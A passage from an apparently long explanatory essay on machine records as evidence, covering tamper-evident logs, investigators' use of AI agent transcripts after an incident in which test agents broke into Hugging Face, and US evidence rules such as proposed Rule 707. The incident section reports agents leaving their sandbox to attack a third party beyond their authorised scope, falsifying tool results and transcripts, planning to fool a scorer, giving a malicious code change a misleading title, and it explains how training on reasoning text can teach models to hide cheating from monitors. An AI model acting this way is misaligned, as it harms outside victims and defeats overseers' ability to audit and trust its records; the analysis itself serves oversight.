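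But an editor who recalculates every hash from entry 2 onwards produces a chain with no mismatches. This takes a computer a fraction of a second, because the hash function is public. The only sign of the change is that the chain now ends in e1c7 instead of 5b26. A hash chain is therefore useful only if the editor lacks something needed to rebuild it, or if somebody else has kept the original final hash.

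### Secret keys and signatures

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, took the first approach. They wanted to protect a log on a machine that an attacker might later take over. Their method uses a message authentication code, or MAC, which is like a hash that nobody can calculate without a secret key. The machine changes the key after every entry. The patent *Event auditing system* describes the calculation, which in simplified form is

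*t*ₙ = MAC(*k*ₙ, *t*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ)

*k*ₙ₊₁ = H(*k*ₙ)

Here *k*ₙ is the key for entry *n*, and *t*ₙ is the tag the machine stores beside the entry. The machine erases each key once it has calculated the next one.

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine after entry 3. The machine now holds only the fourth key, and a hash function can't practically be run backwards to recover the second, so the intruder can change the words of entry 2 but can't produce a matching tag. A trusted person elsewhere has kept the first key and can calculate all the later keys from it to check the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey's method also prevents the intruder from reading the earlier entries, which would matter in a log about residents' care.

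This protects the night's log from an administrator who gains access the next morning, as long as nobody in the building has the first key. If the manager has kept a copy, he can calculate every key and write a new log in which each tag is correct, so the carer would have no reason to trust the check.

Digital signatures partly solve this problem. With a MAC, anyone who can check a tag can also forge one, because both take the same key. A signature uses a private key to sign and a public key to check, so the carer's lawyer could verify the log without being able to change it. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes a message in which Kelsey credits Jason Holt with extending the method to signatures and says that they make it "far more practical".

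Even with signatures, the holder of the private key can sign a false log. Later designs therefore also aim to protect old entries when an intruder obtains the current key. *BAF and FI-BAF* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2012) states the requirement as preventing an intruder from forging or selectively deleting earlier entries. Selective deletion is a particular danger in the care home because a log missing only the override looks like the log of an ordinary night, whereas an empty log would raise suspicion.

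### Leaving a hash with someone outside

The second approach is to send the latest hash to someone who has no reason to help the operator change the log. The care home might send it to a regulator every hour. The regulator doesn't need to store or read the log, and can't reconstruct the entries from the hash. If the home produces the log after an accident, the regulator recalculates the chain and compares the result with the hash it received.

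The protection this gives depends on how often the care home sends a hash. If it sends hashes at 02:00 and 03:00, someone who controls the recorder and its keys at 02:20 can rewrite the record of the collision before the next hash is sent. If it sent a hash every minute, they would have less than a minute to do it.

To create a trusted time stamp, an outside service receives the log's hash, attaches the current time from a reliable clock and signs the two together. A stamp from 02:15 would show that the log existed by then, so nobody could have composed it the next morning. It wouldn't show when the events happened, or that they happened at all. A false entry typed at 02:14 would receive the same stamp.

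Outside deposits can also reveal missing entries at the end of a chain. If someone removes entry 3 from the example, entries 1 and 2 still have the correct hashes, and the log appears to end at 02:13:58, before the collision. Schneier and Kelsey's changing keys don't prevent this, although they make it hard to continue the log afterwards, because the machine has already erased the key that the next entry would need. An investigator might notice the sudden end if the recorder normally wrote a heartbeat every second, but the heartbeat would also stop if the robot lost power. A regulator that has a hash from 02:15 covering entry 3 can show that entries are missing.

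### Checking one entry with a Merkle tree

Checking a long chain is slow, because an auditor who wants to compare an early entry with the latest hash has to recalculate all the hashes in between. The auditor also has to see every later entry, including those about other residents. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by combining the hashes in pairs. For four entries, where *g*₁ to *g*₄ are the hashes of the individual entries,

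*a* = H(*g*₁ ‖ *g*₂)

*b* = H(*g*₃ ‖ *g*₄)

root = H(*a* ‖ *b*)

Suppose an auditor has kept the root and wants to know whether entry 2 is still in the log. The care home supplies entry 2 together with *g*₁ and *b*. The auditor calculates *g*₂ from the entry, then *a*, then the root. If the result matches the root the auditor kept, the entry is the original, and the auditor hasn't had to read the other three. For the 17,280 records of an eight-hour night, the care home would supply at most 15 hashes.

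In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) designed a system based on such a tree. They assumed that the log's operator may be dishonest and that outside auditors challenge the operator to prove it is behaving correctly. The auditors must be able to confirm that individual events are still in the log and that the present log is consistent with what they saw earlier.

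The four-entry tree shows how the second check works. When the log had only two entries, its root was *a*. An auditor who kept *a* can now ask the care home for *b*, join the two and calculate the new root. If someone has since edited entry 2, the old *a* no longer fits the new tree. Auditors should also compare their roots with each other, because a dishonest care home could keep two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to the resident's family.

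Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. In their conference slides, Crosby and Wallach report that the system could add more than 1,750 events a second and carry out more than 8,000 audits a second. The care-home robot writes less than one record a second. Crosby and Wallach also explain in the slides that they preferred this system to the commercial products of the time, which stored logs on devices that could write data but not change it, because such a device is secure only if it works correctly, and its owner has to take that on trust.

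### False entries and missing entries

All of these methods protect an entry only after the recorder has written it. Kelsey says in the same message that cryptographic logs work only "if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". Crosby and Wallach also assume that the machines sending events to the log are trustworthy.

Even an honest entry that nobody has altered can be false. Suppose the wall panel is still unconnected, and the diary software adds "no override received" to a hash chain at 02:15. The regulator receives the hash, and a time-stamping service signs it. Months later, anyone can verify that the entry is unaltered, but it is still false. The successful check may also make the entry more persuasive at a hearing, because people may take "verified" to mean "true".

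Making integrity certain strengthens the whole argument only modestly. In the earlier calculation, where each of the five steps had a 90% chance of holding, it would raise the chance that all five hold from about 59% to about 66%. Integrity matters more when someone with access to the log has a strong motive to change it, as both the carer and the care home do after the scald.

An event that the recorder never logged doesn't break the hash chain. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the recorder numbers only the events it logs. If the maker's software didn't log overrides, the entries before and after an override would still be numbered 1 and 2, and every hash would be correct.

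An investigator can find such a gap by comparing the log with a record that another device made independently. The wall panel could keep its own count of button presses and send its own hashes to the regulator. If the panel had counted one press that night and the robot's log contained no override, the investigator would know that one of the records was wrong. A camera in the corridor might show which one. The comparison would fail only if both devices missed the press or someone had made both omit it, so it is better if they don't share a power supply, a network connection or an administrator.

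## Reading agents' transcripts after an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had kept the agents' transcripts, and outside investigators used them to work out what the agents had done and why.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. An agent passes by submitting a "flag", a piece of data that it should be able to get only by breaking into its target. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. The test's developers estimate that in 30–40% of the targets, the intended weakness can't be used to break in. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some of them found they could leave messages for each other on an internal server. Hundreds of the agents that used this message board later attacked Hugging Face between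 July 11 and 13.

Two reports on the incident came out on August 26. OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the intrusion and the company's response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on the agents. Two METR researchers wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, after six days at OpenAI's offices.

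### Which records the investigators received

OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. The investigators had about 80 transcripts at first and then about 285. This kind of search favours agents that took part in steps the searcher already knew about, and it can miss agents that did preparatory work. The selected transcripts don't show how many agents the search missed.

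To check how much of the relevant activity their transcripts covered, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board and picked out 15 that concerned the attack. They could trace only 3 of the 15 to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found 6, and its own larger test suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

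OpenAI then chose transcripts by a simpler rule. It searched the ExploitGym runs of two models from July 7 to 13 for the board's address and supplied the 1,196 transcripts that contained it. This time, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that had posted them, and six more to agents that had probably written them. This result would have been unlikely if fewer than 95% of the board's messages had come from agents in these transcripts.

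A care home could create the same problem by handing over its robot's log only for nights when the robot logged an override. An investigator could test for this similarly, by picking random button presses from the wall panel's record and looking for them in the robot's log.

Even the larger set had gaps. When the software reset an agent's workspace, it wiped the most recent part of the transcript and of the agent's own memory. One agent later found messages on the board that it had evidently written, and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. If someone had asked it earlier, it might have sincerely denied sending them. Allowing for such gaps, METR estimates that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

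The second record was a copy of the board. It held about 20 million entries, most of which were not messages. The agents began their messages with "zz" so that they would appear first in a list, and filtering by that prefix left about 1.2 million entries to examine. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had split to fit. The entries came to over 70,000 messages and files once reassembled. Agents also communicated in other places, but METR's searches suggest these carried only a small share of the traffic.

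Neither record was beyond doubt. Some agents tried to edit or delete messages on the board, though the investigators saw none succeed. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran the board. OpenAI didn't copy the board until July 20, so the agents could have changed it before then. METR also had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, though it noticed no sign of redaction. Hashes left with an outsider during the tests would have made both points easier to check.

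### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI both made and operated these agents, so the investigators relied on a company with a stake in the result for their evidence. They could ask OpenAI for data but couldn't search its systems directly. They also couldn't question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

The two sides had also agreed on seven questions, about matters such as the agents' instructions, reasoning, collaboration and attempts at concealment. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had investigated the incident, and how training had produced the behaviour. Even if METR's report is right about every agent, it therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI was careless. The most damaging facts on that question come from OpenAI's own report.

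OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication. The investigators gave the company more than 100 passages of reasoning text, but it let them publish only thirty word for word, and they had to paraphrase others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in its report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

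METR needs good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders again. It says that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing, but that it stands by its conclusions.

In early August, the investigators offered OpenAI a choice between supplying much broader data and accepting a published warning that the data were incomplete. OpenAI chose the warning because collecting the data would take too long, but it later supplied most of what the investigators needed. During the third visit, the investigators learned that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts, which a report based on the first selection of data would have missed.

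Shortly after the incident became public, METR called on AI companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted independent researchers to conduct or at least review these investigations. An outsider who can choose which records to see doesn't have to rely on the company's judgment of what is relevant.

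### How the investigators read and counted

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. It went through all the transcripts twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving humans. It flagged relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Further copies of the model then summarised the results, and the investigators read selected passages themselves.

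This produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and some of the mistakes in it went unnoticed for a while. One copy overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation, and METR found that its summaries often favored the agent they described. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change as harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this description was deceptive. METR saw no evidence that the model was covering for the agent, but says it might have missed such behavior. A second model from another company would have been a useful check, at least on the most important passages.

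The headline figures depend on this process to different degrees. The count of about 1,200 agents on the board comes mainly from searching for the board's address, which anyone with the transcripts could repeat. The count of about 700 attackers comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements. It includes agents that clearly tried to help the attack, such as by looking for exposed passwords, even if they never entered Hugging Face's systems. Each "agent" is one run of a model, and almost all of the 700 were runs of the same two models.

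Counting agents by the names they used would have been riskier, because agents chose their own names on the board and anyone could post under any name. The investigators relied on the larger set of transcripts to confirm that a name usually belonged to a single agent. The agents had the same problem. On July 13, one admitted that it had accidentally posted as another, and several then began to sign important messages digitally. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys for checking the signatures.

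The transcripts had no time stamps for individual actions. Agents sometimes saw the time, for instance when they ran a command that displays the date, and the investigators estimated the times between these points. They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the others. In about 139,000 such tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was off by nine hours. The tests also overrepresented stretches with many known times. The estimates were accurate enough to follow the attack hour by hour, but not always to establish which of two agents made a discovery first.

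### What the agents did and what they wrote about why

METR based some of its findings on what the agents did and others on what the agents wrote about their reasons, and the two kinds need different checks.

| Finding | What it rests on | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files | The copy of the board | OpenAI copied the board a week after the attack |
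| About 700 agents joined the attack | Actions in the transcripts | A model classified the actions |
| At least 96 agents falsified tool results | Results that don't fit the commands, and the steps that prepared them | Subtler cases could have escaped notice |
| Most agents joined mainly to learn about the scoring | Reasoning text from 100 agents | The investigators did not check the classifications closely |
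| Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task | Reasoning text from 10 to 30 agents | The sample was small |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive humans | Few passages of reasoning text about doing so | Agents may not have written it down |

The finding about scoring changed the accepted account of the incident. The transcripts show that within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. One of them extracted a real flag and confirmed that it matched. The agents therefore had little need to steal answers two days later, although Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test.

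The agents wrote that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to learn from Hugging Face's data how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not running such a check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. An event log would have shown the break-in and the downloads, but only the agents' writing could show the reason for them.

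To measure motives, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons for joining the attack that 100 agents gave during the busiest hour, allowing several labels per agent. Interest in the scorer appeared in 97 agents, interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and helping other agents in 21. When limited to one main motive per agent, the model labeled about 60% with the scorer and about 30% with solutions or records.

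These two motives overlap because another agent's records might also reveal how the scoring worked, so the percentages are uncertain. The broader conclusion is firmer because it doesn't rest on the labels alone. If an agent already has a way to calculate the answer and keeps looking, it is probably looking for something else.

Agents also wrote things that counted against them. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. These statements are strong evidence that the agents had the relevant information about their limits, since a model trying to look good would have left them out. At least one agent called the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it.

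The evidence that agents tried to deceive people is weaker. The searches found few passages where an agent considered how to hide from humans. But the malicious change to Hugging Face's code was titled "Draft: CI diagnostics", which would mislead a human reviewer whatever the agent intended. In this case, the misleading title is better evidence than the lack of a stated intention.

The falsified tool results complicate this division, because they affected the record of actions. Agents found a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another, or to replace a command's result. In one test, a command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but it returned "SPOOFTEST" at once. The result was already false when the software recorded it, so a hash chain would have preserved the false result unchanged.

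The agents' preparations were still visible, and every case METR found was a small, obvious test. But an investigator can't assume that tool results are independent of the agent just because ordinary software recorded them. The search of the care-home robot's records returned "0 entries", which is good evidence only if the robot could not interfere with the search software.

### Why reasoning text is useful evidence

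A model writes its reasoning while it is working, before anyone has accused it of anything. On long tasks, it often needs the written steps to make progress. An investigator can also compare a stated plan with what the agent did next. If an agent writes that it will test a false result and then does so, the plan and the action support each other. But the experiments with hints showed that the text can leave out things that influenced the model.

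The agents' written reasoning was especially valuable here because they seem not to have tried to falsify it. They worked hard to falsify their tool results, which they expected the scorer to read, but METR found no sign that they tried to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer that read it would have caught them at once. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?"

METR suggests that OpenAI's training may explain this. The company tries to avoid training on reasoning text, so the agents may have learned that scorers don't look at it. METR also says the agents may have got the idea from the paper describing ExploitGym.

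Developers let the grader, the program that scores the model in reinforcement learning, see only the model's actions and final answer. Suppose the grader also sees the reasoning, and gives a low score to a model that cheats on a programming task after writing "I'll just copy the expected output." The model can now score better by solving the task honestly or by cheating without writing about it. If the task is hard and the grader often misses cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention, training will favour the second. The developer would see the incriminating sentences disappear and might conclude that the cheating had stopped.

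If the grader never sees the reasoning, the model gains nothing by leaving the plan out. An invented example shows how much this can matter to an investigator. Suppose that a model with something to conceal says so in its reasoning 60% of the time, and a model with nothing to conceal writes something similar 1% of the time. For someone who began at even odds, finding no such statement lowers the chance of concealment to

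0.40 / (0.40 + 0.99) ≈ 29%

Now suppose that training on the text has cut the 60% to 6%. The chance after finding nothing is then

0.94 / (0.94 + 0.99) ≈ 49%

The investigator has learned almost nothing from the clean transcript.

Developers can still read the text, or have another model monitor it, as long as the results don't feed into the reward. If the monitor finds cheating, they can stop the run or repair the task. But if they keep adjusting the training until the monitor stops flagging cheating, they may end up selecting a model whose cheating the monitor can't detect. Training on the text is probably less risky in a phase that rewards only clear writing, not success at the task, because the model then gains nothing by cheating and has no cheating to hide.

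Keeping the reasoning text from the grader doesn't protect it completely. The same model writes both the reasoning and the final answer, so habits it learns for one may spread to the other. Models may also start to do more of their work without writing it down, or write it in a shorthand that people can't follow. The investigators already had trouble following some passages and marked parts of their paraphrases as guesses. OpenAI has said that the reasoning of its later model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor.

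### Records that nobody acted on

OpenAI had evidence of the message board well before the attack. Its report says that in late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier version of the board and noticed forbidden internet access. Staff traced a security tool's June 27 alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages through the server, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop.

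The agents' heavy use of the server made it fail on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, restricted what agents could do with its replacement, and resumed the tests on July 7. According to the company, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the board existed or what it meant. The next day, agents set up a new one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signs as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The staff who responded on June 27 had found one of the most important facts about the incident two weeks before the attack.

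Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity on its own systems until July 19. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's conference talk, the company realised that its own agents were behind the attack only after it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials they had used and learned that these had already been cancelled.

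OpenAI reported that safeguards used in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The company had left them off so that the test would measure the models' full abilities. METR did not examine OpenAI's claim about detection in detail, but thought one of the missing safeguards, which screens for hacking, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

Discovery took longer when OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI did not discover the access until August, and it told the Australian government in September. In the Hugging Face case, the victim had cut off the attackers before OpenAI knew about them. Even a perfect transcript from June could not have helped anyone protect the Medicare portal until somebody read it and passed on the warning.

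## How courts classify and test what a machine says

The investigators at OpenAI could read the transcripts they received and decide for themselves what to believe. A court has less freedom because rules of evidence limit what a judge or jury may consider. Those rules developed around human witnesses, and American judges and lawyers still disagree about how to classify a machine's account under them.

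### Oath, cross-examination and hearsay

Suppose the care-home dispute goes to trial in the United States. The manager wants to testify that a nurse told him she had seen the carer press the override on the wall panel. The judge would normally stop him, because the nurse's remark is hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true. The nurse has to testify herself, under oath, and can be prosecuted if she lies. The jury can watch her answer, and the carer's lawyer can cross-examine her about how far away she stood and whether she has a grudge.

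These procedures test for four weaknesses in human accounts. The speaker may be insincere, may be ambiguous, may have forgotten what happened, or may have misperceived it. Lawyers call these the "hearsay dangers", though they also affect testimony in court.

A machine's record can have comparable faults, but the procedures don't carry over well. An oath relies on conscience and fear of punishment, which a bumper switch lacks and a language model may lack too. Nobody can question the switch, and the care-home robot could answer questions in court only from the records someone had given it. The lawyer would get a new self-report, possibly from a newer version of the model, and would learn little about how the robot produced the first one.

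Some American courts hold that only a person can make a hearsay statement. *Machine Testimony* (Roth, 2017) discusses the case of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, whom prosecutors charged with illegally re-entering the United States after deportation. He claimed that officers had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. One officer had read her position from a GPS device and entered the coordinates into Google Earth, which put a labelled marker north of the border. The appeals court accepted that a marker placed by a person would have been "classic hearsay". Because a program had placed this one, the court treated it like physical evidence and left concerns about its accuracy to other rules, mainly those on authentication.

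Delaware's highest court had taken the opposite view in 2008, when it excluded driving estimates from the website MapQuest as hearsay. The two programs did similar work, so how each court classified the output explains the different results better than how reliable the output was.

### Roth's account of machine credibility

Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that some machine evidence depends on the credibility of its source, just as human testimony does. A jury that relies on a Google Earth marker to decide where an arrest happened has to trust whatever produced the marker, whether or not that source has a mind.

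She describes "black box dangers" in place of the hearsay dangers, and these take three main forms. A machine may be false by design, because its programming leads it to convey something untrue. Its output may be imprecise or ambiguous, as when the entry "contact" could refer to a bed or a curtain. Or the machine may analyse an event wrongly. Human mistakes in programming, input or operation can cause these faults, as can worn parts or conditions around the machine.

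Falsehood by design doesn't require the machine to intend anything. Volkswagen's cars are an example, and a care-home robot that had learned in training to leave overrides out of its reports would be another. So even if a machine cannot deceive, there is still a danger of falsehood by design, which is the danger that most resembles lying.

Some courts and scholars reply that the real source of a machine's output is the programmer or operator, so courts should hear from them. Roth accepts that these people share responsibility for the output but denies that they are its only source. Human experts also depend on what they learned from others, yet courts treat an expert's opinion as the expert's own. A programmer may be unable to explain why the machine produced a particular result. An expert who simply reads the result aloud may make matters worse by giving it "a veneer of scrutiny".

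Roth also identifies machine evidence that doesn't depend on the machine's credibility. Some machines only pass on what a person said, as an email program does. Others are tools that help a person carry out a test. A party may also offer a machine's output for a purpose other than proving it true. If the resident's daughter sued the home for misleading her, she could offer the robot's summary, "Light contact with the bed", to show what the home had told her, even if the summary was inaccurate.

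Despite these dangers, Roth doesn't want a general ban on risky machine evidence. A ban modelled on the hearsay rule would rely on the oath and cross-examination, which machines can't undergo. It could also make courts rely again on the human witnesses whose failings encouraged the use of machines. She thinks the hearsay rule works poorly even for people, because it excludes much relevant evidence and its exceptions rest largely on tradition.

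Her alternative is a set of safeguards that give the jury enough information to judge the machine. Some, such as software testing and standard operating procedures, apply before anyone uses it. Before trial, the opposing side could run the machine with different inputs, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert. It could also obtain the machine's earlier outputs and, where necessary, its source code. At trial, judges could require proof of reliability from machines that do an expert's work, let lawyers present evidence against the machine's accuracy, and instruct the jury about its weaknesses. For some machines, the law might also require corroboration.

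### Sorting the care-home diary

Roth's scheme works best when applied to each diary entry separately, because one document may contain several kinds of evidence. The table adds a typed note and a speed reading to the entries already described.

| Entry | What the reader has to trust | How it might mislead | A useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carer's typed note, "Resident asleep" | The carer | She may not have looked | Question her |
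| "BUMPER contact, front left" | The switch, the clock and the logging software | The switch may stick | Press the switch and check the entry against another clock |
| A speed calculated from the wheels | The wheel sensors and the formula | A wheel may slip | Measure the speed from outside |
| "0 entries" from a search for overrides | The search program and the log it reads | It may search the wrong log or too short a period | Send an override from each control and search again |
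| "No override was received during the delivery" | The model, its instructions and the records in its context | It may claim more than the search supports | Change the records and see whether the sentence changes |

The typed note is the carer's own statement, so the ordinary hearsay rule applies to it even though it comes from the robot's memory. The bumper entry and the speed depend on the machine, but an engineer can test them with simple equipment, without working out what a language model was doing.

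The self-report needs a different test. Before trial, the carer's and the manager's experts could add a logged override at 02:13:58 to the records, leave everything else unchanged, and have the same model write up the night again, perhaps twenty times. If it mentioned the override every time, that would be some evidence that its original sentence depended on the log. If it often still wrote "No override was received", the original sentence would deserve little weight. They could also remove the search result and see whether the model reported that it had no information.

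Even with a good result, the sentence would be only as reliable as the log, so a jury shouldn't treat it as independent confirmation of the search it repeats.

### What authentication leaves untested

Before an American court admits a machine's record, the party offering it has to authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party says it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard for this. The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the record genuine.

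Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate the output of a process or system with evidence that describes the system and shows that it "produces an accurate result". An engineer might explain how a robot's recorder works and testify that it logged every override in a series of tests. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify the same facts in writing, and that person doesn't have to appear unless there is a dispute. English courts have gone further and presumed that a computer was working properly.

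Although Rule 901(b)(9) refers to an "accurate result," the judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably find the result accurate, not whether it probably is. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that the rule confuses authentication with reliability, and a warning that abolishing it could disrupt the authentication of other evidence, including simple machine output. According to the official note to Rule 902(13), a certificate doesn't prevent the other side from objecting that the information is unreliable.

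In the care home, an engineer who had tested only the tablet could honestly certify the recorder. The certificate would help show that the log came from this robot, but it wouldn't reveal gaps such as the unconnected wall panel. Authentication therefore mainly tests integrity, partly tests knowledge, and hardly tests completeness or inference.

The federal committee that drafts evidence rules has a working draft of a related new rule, 901(c), for "deepfakes", meaning convincing fakes made with generative AI. A party alleging a fake would first need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual.

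Under that rule, the mother's lawyer in McCarthy's story couldn't have forced an inquiry just by pointing out that the robot's recordings could be fakes. Courts already resist such arguments. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily text messages can be faked, because the defendant hadn't connected it to the messages in his case. The new rule also wouldn't cover a diary altered without generative AI, so if someone deleted the override line by hand, the ordinary, lower standard would still apply.

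Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026).

### The text and history of Rule 707

American law tests human experts more strictly than machine output. Under Rule 702, the party who calls an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. If an expert relies on an AI system, the court can examine the system under the same rule. Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply if a party instead offers the output with a certificate, or through a witness who ran the system but doesn't know how it works.

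*Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (Law360, 2024) reports that the drafting committee, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, agreed in November 2024 to work on closing this gap. The result was proposed Rule 707, which covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert witness and that would fall under Rule 702 if a human witness testified to it. The court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The rule exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

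According to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8 to 1 on May 2, 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The Standing Committee, which oversees the drafting committees, approved publication that June. The comment period ran from August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026 and included two public hearings.

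The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Of the 57 classified in its minutes, 3 supported the rule outright, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The legal advocacy group WLF (2026) pointed out that the term, taken literally, would cover even a computer printout.

On May 7, 2026, the committee considered three revised versions and preferred the middle one. As Furman explains, this version replaces "machine-generated evidence" with a product of "artificial intelligence". Following a 2020 statute, it defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. It drops the exemption for simple instruments but doesn't apply to facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof, such as distances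 on Google Maps. The party offering the output must give the other side reasonable notice and ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system produced it, though other proof may be enough in exceptional circumstances.

The accompanying draft note lists what a judge should look into. Several items match problems with machine diaries described earlier:

- whether the inputs were good enough for the output to be valid;
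- whether anyone had tested the system in circumstances similar to the case;
- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone else can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether evaluators independent of the developer had examined the system;
- whether the opposing party had received enough information about how it works.

A judge should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, although studies that show a low error rate could overcome the objection. The note also recommends that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. Such a warning could be especially useful for a self-report such as "I took the tea to room 12", which reads like the testimony of someone who was there. Jurors can more easily see that a row of numbers needs explaining.

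The committee decided to consult technical experts and practising lawyers before sending the revised version out for comment, and the Standing Committee took no action on the rule at its June 3–4 meeting. The expert panels met in Boston on October 15. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. On November 3, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

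### Whether the rule is needed

The main argument for Rule 707 is that a party shouldn't be able to avoid a reliability test by leaving out the expert. Otherwise, output from an unreliable system might reach the jury more easily when no expert testifies. Roth told the committee that under current law a judge could admit a program's analytical conclusion through a non-expert witness without any scrutiny under Rule 702, and she called this untenable.

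Federal public defenders told the committee that they were already seeing such evidence, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar also considered this a current problem. The defenders distinguished a program that copies the contents of a phone from one that searches the copy for patterns and infers who knows whom. The copy may not need an expert, but the second program draws inferences that an expert would normally draw.

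The Department of Justice replied that the problem had not yet appeared in court and that judges could already require an expert when they needed one. It also worried about common technologies that mix AI with other software. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, raised a similar concern about location data and surveillance footage, which courts now routinely admit.

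Cost could also be a serious difficulty, and some commentators warned that requiring technical experts would favour wealthy litigants. A carer who wanted to use the diary in her defence might have to pay an expert to explain a robot that the care home chose and another company built. But without that test, she would have just as much trouble if the home used an unreliable diary against her. Accepting independent validation studies instead of an expert would reduce the cost, if such studies existed for her robot.

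Other critics wanted a rule written for machines from the start. In testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for its January hearing, one witness objected that every reader would have to translate the vocabulary of human experts into the world of "machines, models and algorithms". The committee kept the link to Rule 702 because separate standards would subject the same output to one test when an expert presented it and another when no expert did.

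Ontario is considering rules that rely more on disclosure. The proposed rules for its civil courts would require parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). In the care-home case, disclosing the prompts would reveal the manager's instruction to omit overrides from the summaries sent to families.

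Rule 707 has a gap for machine diaries, which its supporters and critics have discussed less than its definition of AI. The rule applies only to evidence that a human witness would need expertise to give. A carer needs no expertise to testify that the robot touched the bed at 02:14, or that nobody pressed the panel while she was watching, so the robot's sentences on those points might fall outside the rule even though a language model wrote them. The rule would more clearly cover a technical conclusion such as "the collision was due to wheel slip, not excess speed". A judge could still treat the simple sentences as expert evidence because they came from an analysis of logs, but the rule's text doesn't clearly require this, and operators are most likely to rely on the simple sentences.

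### Bellin's proposal to extend the hearsay rule

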